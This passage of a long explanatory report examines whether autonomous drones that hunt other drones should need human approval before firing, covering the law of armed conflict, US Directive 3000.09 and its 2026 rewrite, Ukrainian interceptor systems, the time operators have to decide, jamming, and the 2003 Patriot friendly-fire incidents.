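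The answers also depend on how often software and people misidentify friendly aircraft. Canning's proposal works only if such mistakes are rare and the ones that occur hit uncrewed machines. The ICRC's limits can work with a somewhat higher error rate, because under them the weapon encounters fewer friendly and civilian aircraft.

Whether human approval prevents the remaining mistakes depends on what the operator can check. An operator who can telephone the neighbouring brigade may well save its drone, but one who sees only the software's label will probably repeat the software's mistake. In that case, a smaller zone and a shorter patrol would protect the brigade better than human approval.

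## What the law and military policy allow

No treaty prohibits autonomous weapons as such, and in wartime the law of armed conflict lets a force destroy the enemy's reconnaissance drones. Most of the rules that would stop the patrolling drone from firing autonomously are military policy, which a defence ministry can rewrite. The law matters more if the circling aircraft belongs to a television crew, or if the two sides are not yet at war.

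### Lawful targets in wartime

The usual test for whether a force may attack an object comes from the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which most states have joined. The United States has not, but it applies a similar test. The object must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. An enemy army's reconnaissance drone contributes by its nature, and destroying it brings an advantage whenever it could reveal positions or direct artillery. It does not have to be armed or about to attack, and a force may shoot it down on its way home. Because the drone has no crew aboard, the rules that protect aircrew who surrender or bail out do not apply.

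The duty of distinction still requires commanders to direct attacks only at military objectives. The duty of precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose a method that keeps harm to civilians low, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. They must also hold fire if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, which could happen if the wreckage would fall on a busy street.

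Which precautions are feasible depends on the situation. When a target is circling slowly, the operator often has time to take a second look or call the neighbouring brigade. If the operator may lose the link, people have to take more of the precautions before take-off, for example by setting the weapon to hold fire when its evidence is weak.

Civilian drones make it much harder to verify that a target is lawful. A television crew's quadcopter is a civilian object, but an identical one becomes a lawful target when a soldier uses it to correct artillery fire. A picture of the aircraft cannot show the difference. A control signal from an enemy position, or shelling that follows the drone's route, would be better evidence.

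In doubtful cases, the Protocol also requires attackers to presume that an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a house or school, is not in military use. A shop-bought quadcopter arguably fits that description in a city park, but the argument is weaker over a front line where both armies fly thousands of them. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in July 2023, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This presumption is in tension with a "weapons free" order, which lets a unit fire at unknown drones. A commander who gives such an order needs some other reason to believe that unknown drones are military, for example that civilians have left the area and know that the airspace is closed.

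The neighbouring brigade's drone gets much less legal protection than the television crew's. The rule of distinction protects civilians and civilian objects, so a force that mistakenly destroys its own equipment has not normally broken it. A weapon could therefore pass a legal review even if it often destroyed friendly drones, as long as it spared civilians. Because the law leaves this gap, rules of engagement and weapons policy have to protect the brigade.

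### Peacetime airspace

In peacetime, a state may not shoot down a drone merely because of who owns it. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, which governs international aviation, each state controls the airspace above its territory, and another state's military aircraft may not enter without permission. A government that destroys an intruder must still normally show that force was necessary and proportionate, and it may have less forceful options against a small drone, such as jamming. Over international waters, neither state may exclude the other, so shooting down the other's drone usually has to be justified as self-defence. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in 2019, it said the drone had entered Iranian airspace, and the United States said it had not. An autonomous weapon would have had to determine the drone's position from navigation data, which jamming can corrupt.

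Most unknown drones over a country's own territory belong to hobbyists, companies or public agencies. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, makes it a crime to destroy one without authority, and gives the armed forces limited powers to disable or destroy drones that threaten designated sites.

The Pentagon has been pressing base commanders to act sooner against drones. Its December 2025 guidance treats an unauthorised drone flight as a surveillance threat before the aircraft crosses a base's perimeter. This makes practical sense, because a drone with a good camera can film a runway from well outside the fence, and responding earlier gives defenders more time. But they also have to judge aircraft over nearby roads and houses, where many people fly legally. Treating a flight as a threat does not determine whether to jam the drone, look for its operator or shoot it down, let alone whether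 software may make that choice.

In a memo of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the officials who approve counter-drone requests to treat delays as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The memo covered bases, critical infrastructure and other sites in the United States, and Hegseth singled out slow safety reviews and slow permission to use radio frequencies. In a corrected copy dated 5 November, he told senior officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The corrected copy also omits a passage about a dedicated lawyer for drone programmes, and completed legal reviews now go to the department's general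 counsel through the task force's own legal adviser.

The memo covers obtaining and using counter-drone equipment. It does not authorise autonomous fire, but it does change the incentives of officials who decide on requests. They now create a record of risk when they refuse a request, but not when they approve a bad one. Safety reviews still cover the danger of a mistaken shot, such as the one in Texas in which a military laser destroyed another federal agency's drone.

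### Directive 3000.09

The main policy for an American armed drone in a war zone is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The original 2012 version created a special review for autonomous weapons. The 2023 version that replaced it kept the review but changed the exemptions.

Both versions require that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither requires a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official still maintains that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe how American forces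 have operated, but the directive does not require it.

The directive uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that an operator is watching and can override. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Choosing a single aircraft or a particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as selecting a target, but choosing a whole model does not. If an operator orders the patrolling drone to destroy any Orlan-10 (a common Russian reconnaissance drone) it meets, the drone is still an autonomous weapon.

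An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest American officer, take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They must verify, among other things, that:

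- the weapon finishes its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks an operator;
- its design accounts for risks to "non-targets";
- realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures, support its reliability;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

This review deals with friendly fire more directly than the law does. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, which includes the neighbouring brigade's drone. The Pentagon aims to reduce such mistakes to "acceptable levels", which the directive says does not mean never engaging targets. The directive gives no number, so the reviewers must decide how many friendly drones are an acceptable loss. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous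 weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the review, so outsiders cannot tell what level of loss the reviewers accept.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 waiver clause, the deputy secretary could not waive the legal review. The 2023 clause omits that restriction, although another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

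### Exemptions, and what counts as defending

Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review and go through ordinary procurement, testing and legal checks. The exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would include many jammers. It also covers supervised autonomous weapons that attack equipment to defend a staffed base, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, against urgent or massed attacks.

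The 2023 text added an exemption from senior review for supervised weapons that attack materiel targets "for defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". The 2012 exemption for supervised defence covered only crewed installations and platforms, so a weapon protecting a robotic vehicle had to go through that review. This is a substantial change for drones that shoot at drones, although Lawfare's 2023 description of the new directive as "substantively not that different from the original" is fair for the directive as a whole.

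Whether the exemption for uncrewed vehicles covers the patrolling drone depends on the word "defending", which the directive does not define. If the armed drone is escorting a column of robotic supply vehicles and the circling aircraft appears to be following them, destroying the aircraft is defensive in an ordinary sense, because artillery could hit the column minutes after the aircraft finds it. The wording also favours this reading. Filming is not obviously an attack, but the exemption does not require the weapon to be intercepting attempted attacks, as the exemption for bases and crewed vehicles does.

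The broad reading would exempt nearly every supervised drone hunter from senior review, because a drone hunter is itself a deployed uncrewed vehicle and could fire autonomously at anything that might be watching it. A more sensible reading would require an identifiable vehicle to protect and some sign that the reconnaissance drone endangers it. A patrol with orders to clear the sky ahead of an infantry attack would then need senior review. So would a patrol protecting soldiers in an open trench, unless the Pentagon counts a trench as an installation and surveillance as part of an attack. On this reading, defending robotic trucks would require less review than defending infantry, which the drafters may not have intended.

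Jamming raises a second problem. A weapon counts as operator-supervised if its design lets operators step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A drone with a good override arguably still meets that definition when the enemy jams it, but the argument is weak if its designers expected jamming on most flights. The 2012 directive addressed part of this problem by barring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft from choosing new targets after the aircraft lost its link. The 2023 text has no equivalent sentence, but a weapon built to choose its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it does not qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption.

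The table applies the 2023 text to several versions of the example.

| What the armed drone does | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for an operator to approve each shot, and has no other mode | No | An operator selects every target |
| Chases one aircraft that the operator selected before the link failed | No | The operator had already chosen the target |
| Escorts robotic vehicles and fires, under supervision, at a drone following them | Probably not | It defends deployed uncrewed vehicles, if watching them counts as a danger |
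| Fires, under supervision, at attack drones diving on a staffed base | No | It intercepts an urgent attack on a base with people in it |
| Clears an area of reconnaissance drones, under supervision, ahead of infantry | Probably yes | It is hunting, with no particular vehicle or base to defend |
| Keeps choosing new targets after losing its link | Almost certainly yes | No operator can step in |
| Jams the other drone without asking | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force on equipment |

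A weapon that needs senior review may still pass it, and an earlier approval can cover a similar weapon. If a drone was exempt from review because it was an escort, commanders need specific approval before they can send it to hunt for targets. This rule matters for small drones because a crew may be able to change the mission by loading a different patrol area.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

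On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. It does not specify which exemptions the Pentagon should widen or narrow. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the yearly review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The 2012 text had already required the Pentagon to reissue, cancel or recertify the directive within five years, so the main change is that reviews will be more frequent.

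The Pentagon's deadline for a new directive was 3 September 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have published one, though it may have missed the deadline or issued the directive privately. The 2023 exemptions are so far the latest known. The president's memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some of the new rules on military AI may never become public.

The Pentagon is reorganising its drone forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November under which a new four-star command for uncrewed forces is to be operating by 1 October 2027. Planners had until 4 December to send guidance to the rest of the armed forces, so they were working on it while the public status of the directive was still unclear.

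Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the president's order. He warned that a hurried rewrite that weakened safeguards could lead to friendly fire against American troops and harm allied forces and civilians in countries that host American bases. The United States could lose its bases or overflight rights there after such an incident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one deliberately. The first of his six questions was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also asked about enemy manipulation and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

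The letter cites no past incident and came before any public draft of the rewrite, so it identifies risks without showing that the rewrite will increase them. Its warning about manipulation fits the running example. An enemy who knew how the patrolling drone identified targets might jam an allied drone's transponder and push it off its planned route so that the American weapon would attack it.

Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in not losing their own aircraft, but this may protect allies and neighbouring units less well, since the unit that benefits from firing quickly is often not the one that loses the drone. Horowitz did see a role for Congress in codifying human involvement in decisions to use force.

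By then, the Senate Armed Services Committee had drafted such rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's version of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write the Pentagon's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons and intervene in or end an attack, and the weapons would need fail-safes that return them to manual control. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. In the same draft, the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

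The draft's provisions on records, failure data and testing may be its most useful ones for dealing with friendly fire. After a mistaken shot, the target-selection records would help investigators find out whether the software had mislabelled the drone or the brigade's flight plan had never arrived. The draft would also create a central store of data on failures and near misses, which could show how often a weapon almost fires at a friendly aircraft. It would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check reliability, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

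The provisions were only a committee draft. The requirement to allow supervision does not make clear whether a drone may keep firing once jamming has made supervision impossible. The bill also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it gives more detail than the directive about what a weapon must let people do. Its main advantage is that the Pentagon could not rewrite it alone. In January 2026 the department adopted a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the Arms Control Association read the policy as implying that the department would reconsider earlier restraints. Under that standard, a limit set only by department policy is easier to remove than one in statute.

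### The talks in Geneva, and British policy

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The talks formally concern "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and delegations have argued over whether "lethal" excludes weapons aimed only at equipment. The draft text under discussion in 2025 described these systems as weapons that identify or select a target, and engage it, without intervention by a human user. That description covers an autonomous interceptor drone whether or not anyone is aboard its target.

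The draft would have prohibited only the covered weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. It would have put controls on the rest, such as limits on types of target, area and duration. The Congressional Research Service (2026) links the growing calls for regulation or a ban to ethical concerns, which are much weaker when the target is an uncrewed quadcopter. Even the ICRC would permit some autonomous attacks on military objects.

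The treaty's review conference in November 2026 did not turn the draft into law, so it created no new legal limit on attacks against drones. More than 100 states had pushed for new legal rules, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a campaign to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. Decisions required consensus among all 128 parties, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). On 21 November, states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open, so any single party can still block a binding limit. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous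 weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition, while the Guardian's account, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, emphasizes Russia's role.

National policies therefore fill the gap, and they differ in form. Britain's 2022 policy paper on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can mean watching the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. A British commander might therefore let the patrolling drone fire on its own inside a small area for half an hour, even if jamming cut the link. The paper has no separate exemption for materiel targets, so the same rule applies whether or not the drone is "defending" a vehicle. It also gives a commander less guidance than the American directive on who must approve such a weapon.

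## How drones hunt other drones, and how much time a human has

An operator can approve a shot only with enough time to examine the target and a working link to the weapon. Both depend on how drones hunt each other, a practice now routine in Ukraine. Ukrainian pilots first showed that drones could hunt other drones on a large scale in the summer of 2024, according to RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences*. Using a nose camera to steer, they flew small, fast quadcopters into slow Russian reconnaissance drones below the clouds. In October 2026 Ukraine brought down 1,104 reconnaissance drones by all methods, including guns, missiles and jamming, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026).

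### From the first cue to the hit

An interceptor drone has a small camera and a short flight time, so it can't search the whole sky. Other sensors must first guide it to roughly the right place, a step called cueing. Ground radar can do this if the target flies high enough, but Russia's Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones at first flew below the radar horizon of most defence sites. Ukraine therefore spread cheap acoustic sensors across the country, added mobile spotting teams, and put their reports on a digital map that all air-defence units share.

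A radar cue is typically off by a few hundred metres, according to van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*. The interceptor has to get within a few metres, so it flies to the area and searches with its camera. In their prototype, a program draws a box around anything that looks like a drone and scores its confidence that the box contains one from 0 to 1. The score doesn't indicate whose drone it is.

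The camera also shows very little until the interceptor is close. Its picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. At 300 metres, a drone with a three-metre wingspan, about the size of a Russian Orlan-10, is about 11 pixels wide. That may be enough to steer by, but not to show a national marking. For their simulations, van Hamersveld and colleagues assumed that the program would detect a target in about 18 per cent of frames at 300 metres and 73 per cent at 50 metres.

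Once the program has found the target in several frames, it locks on, meaning it keeps following the same object, and then steers the interceptor towards it. Under the simplest steering rule, pure pursuit, the interceptor keeps its nose pointed at the target and usually ends up chasing it from behind. Under proportional navigation, the faster the line between the two aircraft rotates, the faster the interceptor turns. If that line stops rotating while the distance shrinks, the aircraft are on a collision course. Both methods need an unbroken view and struggle with a target that manoeuvres, so pilots still fly most interceptors by hand in the final approach.

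Van Hamersveld and colleagues replaced these rules with a neural network that turns the camera's measurements directly into throttle and rudder commands. In training, getting within three metres counted as a hit, and four seconds without a detection counted as losing the target. The network then intercepted manoeuvring fixed-wing drones in real flights. *Planar-Sector LOS Guidance for Interception of Agile Targets with Lifting-Wing Quadcopters* (2026) reports outdoor interceptions of agile targets at up to 138 metres with another camera-based method. An interceptor closing at 50 metres a second covers that distance in under three seconds, so an operator who waits for a clear picture before calling off the attack will often be too late.

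### The system that automates 95 per cent

In May 2026 Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation programme, announced a system that carries out most of these steps by itself. MaXon Systems makes it, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*. *Next-generation interceptors*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, says the system automates 95 per cent of the full cycle, from launch to the destruction of a Shahed, but does not explain how that figure was measured.

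The operator does the remaining 5 per cent, which is choosing the target and ordering the attack. The operator watches tracks on a screen, picks one and gives the command, and can cancel the attack at any moment. InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, described the command as "one click". MaXon has therefore automated the flying but left a person to approve the attack, which is the decision at issue in the dispute over autonomous weapons.

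| Step | Hand-flown interceptor | MaXon's system |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Sensors and spotters report a track | The radar network supplies a track |
| Choice of target | Crew | Operator |
| Flight to the area | Pilot | Software |
| Search and lock | Pilot, watching video | Software |
| Final approach | Usually the pilot, sometimes software | Software |
| Abort | Pilot | Operator, while the link works |

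A mistake can still happen between the operator's decision and the hit. The operator chooses a track, but the onboard program selects the object to lock on to. If the cue is off by 300 metres and a friendly drone is nearby, the interceptor could attack the friendly drone even though the operator chose the right track. This is less likely with Shaheds, which have a distinctive triangular wing, than with small reconnaissance drones of several similar models.

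The developer tested the system in combat in the Kharkiv region, and Fedorov released a video of it shooting down a Russian drone. The ministry did not publish the number of launches, misses or cancelled attacks, so the published results don't show how often the system works.

### Drones that fire missiles

Larger armed drones can carry the same air-to-air missiles as fighters. In 2002 the US Air Force put Stinger missiles on a Predator drone, which fired at an Iraqi fighter before the fighter shot it down, according to TWZ's *Turkey's Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* (2025). In a 2017 test, a remotely piloted Reaper destroyed a target drone.

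In October 2024 a Reaper drone reportedly fired at an unidentified object off Yemen, with no apparent effect. The congressman who released the video said the crew had permission to fire. The incident resembles the patrolling drone's encounter near the front, and it shows that a person can authorise an attack without anyone knowing what the target is.

In late November 2025 Turkey's Kizilelma, a jet-powered combat drone, destroyed a target drone over the Black Sea coast with a radar-guided missile. Yaylali's *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile* reports that the Kizilelma's own Murad radar detected the target. But five crewed F-16s took part, and TWZ pointed out that they could have supplied the targeting data. It was also unclear whether the F-16 crews, people on the ground or both were controlling the drone, and who authorised the shot is not public.

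The Australian test took place on 8 December 2025, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. Boeing (2025), which makes the MQ-28, called the test an "autonomous weapon engagement" but reported that a crewed Super Hornet fighter identified and tracked the target. It said an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft oversaw the MQ-28, which moved into position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired.

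In a later American test, a YFQ-44A drone fired a real missile at a simulated target. The US Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* stressed that people oversaw the weapon's release but did not say who ordered it. None of these tests shows that a drone can decide for itself whether an unknown aircraft is an enemy, because the organisers had supplied the target.

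### How often interceptors succeed

Ukrainian officials usually give success rates of 60 to 70 per cent. President Zelenskyy put the average at 68 per cent, according to UNITED24 Media. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) claims a "mission success rate exceeding 60%", but does not define a successful mission.

Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, according to Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*. That is about 24 drones for every 100 sorties. In March both figures rose by nearly 55 per cent, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine boosts drone interception rate by 55%, army chief says* (2026), so the ratio hardly changed.

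The higher rates may leave out sorties in which the interceptor never found its target. Crews may also send several interceptors after one drone. In either case both sets of figures could be accurate, but a commander planning how many interceptors to buy should use the lower rates.

Marc Lange, who says he looks for weaknesses in such systems, is much more sceptical. In techwars (2026), Lange wrote that most interceptor demonstrations bring down very few target drones or none. Lange blames cheap sensors, AI control software that glitches outside the laboratory, and buyers who know too little about machine learning to notice. Lange gives no counts and was promoting a series of articles on the subject, so this is only testimony. The sortie figures make it plausible, but most of those interceptors probably had human pilots, so the figures are weak evidence about the software.

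Rates above 90 per cent describe the whole air defence. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's figure of 91.5 per cent for May 2026, for example, covers every means of stopping a long-range drone. None of these statistics lists interceptor hits on friendly drones separately. A crew that never learned of its mistake might even report the hit as a success.

A low hit rate does not favour either side in the argument over human approval. If one sortie in four succeeds, firing without approval destroys fewer enemy drones than its advocates might hope, but a mistaken order is also less likely to destroy a friendly drone.

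### Distance divided by speed

The argument from speed is strongest when a drone is flying straight at its target. The time until it arrives is its distance at first detection divided by its speed. An ordinary Shahed flies at up to 185 km/h, or 51 metres a second, according to the trade site C-UAS Hub. Russia's newer jet-powered models reach 400 to 500 km/h, according to DroneXL (2026), citing The Economist.

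The operator doesn't get all of this time, because the interceptor has to take off and reach the target before the target reaches the defended site. Let *D* be the distance at first detection and *v* the target's speed. If the interceptor must hit the target at least *m* metres from the site, takes *s* seconds to get airborne and flies at speed *u*, the time left for identification and approval is

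(*D* − *m*)/*v* − *m*/*u* − *s*.

In the table, *m* is two kilometres for the two larger drones. The value of *s* is 30 seconds, roughly the take-off time that Butterworth-Hayes lists for Ukraine's Zerov-8 interceptor, and *u* is 350 km/h, roughly the speed that DroneXL gives for another model, the P1-SUN. The calculation ignores climb time.

| Incoming drone | First detected at | Time until it arrives | Time left to identify and approve |
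|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller Shahed, 185 km/h | 10 km | About 195 seconds | About 105 seconds |
| Jet drone, 400 km/h | 10 km | 90 seconds | About 21 seconds |
| Small drone, 20 metres a second | 500 m | 25 seconds | None, unless an interceptor is already flying |

An operator has time to make a phone call about a propeller-driven Shahed. A jet-powered one leaves 21 seconds, which might be enough to check a map but probably not to reach another unit. A small drone that appears at 500 metres leaves no time to launch anything, so defenders need a gun, a jammer or an interceptor that is already in the air.

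The crew can gain time by launching first and deciding later. If the interceptor sets off as soon as the jet appears at 10 kilometres, the two meet after about 62 seconds, some three kilometres from the site. The operator can use nearly all of that minute to identify the target and call the interceptor back if necessary. This requires a working link and an interceptor that can return or destroy itself safely. The Griffen, a British-Ukrainian jet interceptor, can return and land up to ten times, according to sUAS News' *British-Ukrainian interceptor 'Griffen' successfully intercepts Russian kamikaze drone* (2026).

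Better sensors also give the operator more time. Each extra kilometre of detection range adds about 19 seconds against a propeller Shahed and nine against a jet. Where hills or low flight keep the detection range short, placing another sensor further forward may be a better investment than software that replaces the operator.

Faster drones are becoming a more serious problem. Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026, *A war of drones*). In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of the jet drones but stopped 91 per cent of other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*).

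But this gap may be due to the interceptors' speed rather than slow approval. A 350 km/h interceptor cannot catch a 400 km/h drone from behind, so it has to meet the drone from the front and gets one attempt. In Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026), a spokesperson for Skyfall, which makes the P1-SUN, also said existing interceptors were inadequate because of the jets' speed. Removing the operator saves some seconds before launch but doesn't make the interceptor faster.

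### A drone that stays and watches

The larger fixed-wing reconnaissance drones fly at up to 150 km/h at an altitude of two or three kilometres, according to van Hamersveld and colleagues. But a drone that circles what it is watching doesn't fly directly to it, so dividing its distance by its speed is a poor way to estimate how long the operator has.

The more useful deadline is the time between the drone filming a target and artillery shells landing on it. Someone has to notice the target in the video, work out its position and send that position to a gun crew. The crew must aim and fire, and the shell may fly for most of a minute. The total time depends on the crew, their communications and whether a gun is already loaded and pointing in the right direction.

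Suppose it takes five minutes. An operator spends one minute checking the drone's identity, and an interceptor five kilometres away then needs about 80 seconds to take off and arrive. The defenders can destroy the drone with more than two and a half minutes to spare. An armed drone already on patrol needs less time.

This calculation overstates the time available if the drone has been overhead for a while. The artillery's five minutes start when the drone's operator sees a target, which may be long before anyone on the other side sees the drone. If the drone has already been watching a trench for four minutes, a one-minute check could get people killed. Destroying the drone also won't stop a shell already in flight or erase coordinates the operator has sent.

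The earlier comparison of harms can include this delay. As before, *p* is the chance that the drone is friendly, and *F* and *E* are the harms from destroying a friendly drone and sparing an enemy one. Suppose an enemy drone stays for 30 minutes and does its harm evenly over that time. A one-minute check then costs *E*/30 if the drone is hostile. If the check would save a fraction *c* of the friendly drones that the weapon would otherwise attack, it is worth making when

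*pcF* > (1 − *p*)*E*/30.

When half the drones nearby are friendly and losing one does a tenth as much harm as leaving an enemy drone alone, the check is worthwhile if it saves more than a third of the friendly drones. When only one drone in ten is friendly and the relative harms are unchanged, even a perfect check does more harm than it prevents. But losing a friendly drone may be as harmful as leaving an enemy one alone, for example if it is guarding a patrol. The check is then worthwhile if it saves more than about 30 per cent of the friendly drones, even when only one drone in ten is friendly.

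So a target that loiters for a long time does not by itself justify a human check. The case for a check is strong in the crowded airspace where the patrolling drone flies, but weak where almost everything in the air is hostile. It also depends on the operator having more information than the 11 pixels available to the software.

The armed drone's battery can force an earlier decision. Quadcopter interceptors have very short flight times, so one on patrol may have to attack or go home while its operator is still waiting for an answer from the neighbouring brigade. A commander can solve this by sending a replacement, if there is one.

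### Mass attacks

An operator who has time to deal with one drone may not have time to deal with every drone in a mass attack. Russia launched nearly 1,000 drones on the night of 24 March 2026, according to Ryan (2026). Drones in such an attack don't all arrive at one place, but enough can converge on a single site to overwhelm its operators. RUSI describes an attack in which 75 Shahed-type drones came at a Patriot battery one after another. The defenders shot down 73, but the attack still damaged the battery.

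The number of operators needed against such an attack depends on what they have to do. If 75 drones arrive evenly over ten minutes and each approval takes 30 seconds, four operators can approve every shot. If a pilot must instead spend five minutes flying each interception, the defence needs 38 pilots. Automating the flight therefore solves much of the staffing problem while keeping human approval, which may be the best argument for MaXon's design.

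An attacker can respond by sending the drones closer together. If all 75 arrive within a minute, the approvals alone would occupy 38 operators. An operator could approve a whole group after one check, but might then overlook a friendly drone returning on a similar course. Autonomous fire is easier to justify against such an attack, especially when fast drones are diving on a base and friendly aircraft have left the airspace.

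Reconnaissance drones alone rarely cause this kind of overload. The 1,104 that Ukraine brought down in October come to about 36 a day along the whole front. Ukraine also counted more than 43,000 "tactical-level" drones that month, or nearly 1,400 a day, and some of these were presumably observing too. A busy sector may therefore have more small drones than its operators can check. Even then, software could sort the drones by behaviour, let interceptors fire at those diving on a position, and queue the circling ones for an operator.

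### When the link fails

The effect of jamming on an interceptor depends on when the link fails. If it fails before an operator has chosen a target, the interceptor must either hold its fire or select a target autonomously. If it fails after the choice but before the interceptor locks on, the interceptor stops receiving radar updates and may search the wrong patch of sky. If it fails after the lock, an interceptor with onboard guidance can finish the attack, but nobody can call it off. An operator can therefore cancel MaXon's attacks "at any moment" only while the link works.

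Onboard guidance reduces the problem without requiring the software to choose targets. *Project SCOUT* (2026) notes that an earlier interceptor design relied on outside radar and computing, which caused delays and made it ineffective when communications failed. Britain and Ukraine's Octopus interceptor steers itself in the final approach by recognising the target's image. An operator can approve a particular drone as the target while the link works, and the interceptor can then complete the attack without the link. Jamming makes this harder if it starts before the operator has seen the target, or lasts for the whole patrol.

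How often jamming cuts the link to a drone is uncertain. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, found that jamming had limited success against drones and that Russia had not kept pace with Ukraine's drones. This evidence covers only strike drones in one war, and an army facing a better-equipped opponent could lose its links much more often.

A reconnaissance drone also needs a link to direct artillery in real time. If heavy jamming blocks everyone's signals, the drone can't send its video, and holding fire becomes less dangerous. It can still record video and carry it home, but that gives the troops below more time to move. The hardest case is an enemy that jams the armed drone's frequency while keeping its own open. The reconnaissance drone can then direct artillery while the armed drone is cut off from the operator who should approve the shot. Holding fire may get troops killed in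 this case, and the argument for autonomous fire depends mainly on whether commanders have kept friendly drones out of the area beforehand.

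## The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot crews faced a similar choice about crewed aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, sometimes with seconds to decide and a poor link to headquarters. Within two weeks, their missiles destroyed two friendly jets, killing three airmen, and an American pilot attacked a Patriot radar. Software errors contributed to all three incidents. People also made decisions in each, though the officer whose order led to the last launch may not have meant to fire.

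### What a Patriot crew sees

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers sit side by side at separate screens. The software compares each track's flight profile with stored criteria and displays a symbol for an aircraft or a type of missile. Riggs (2004), a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion, writes in *Blue On Blue* that one soldier uses a joystick to "hook" a symbol and start checking whether the object is friendly. The crew sees the software's classification first and has to open a separate tab to see the data behind it, including the track's speed.

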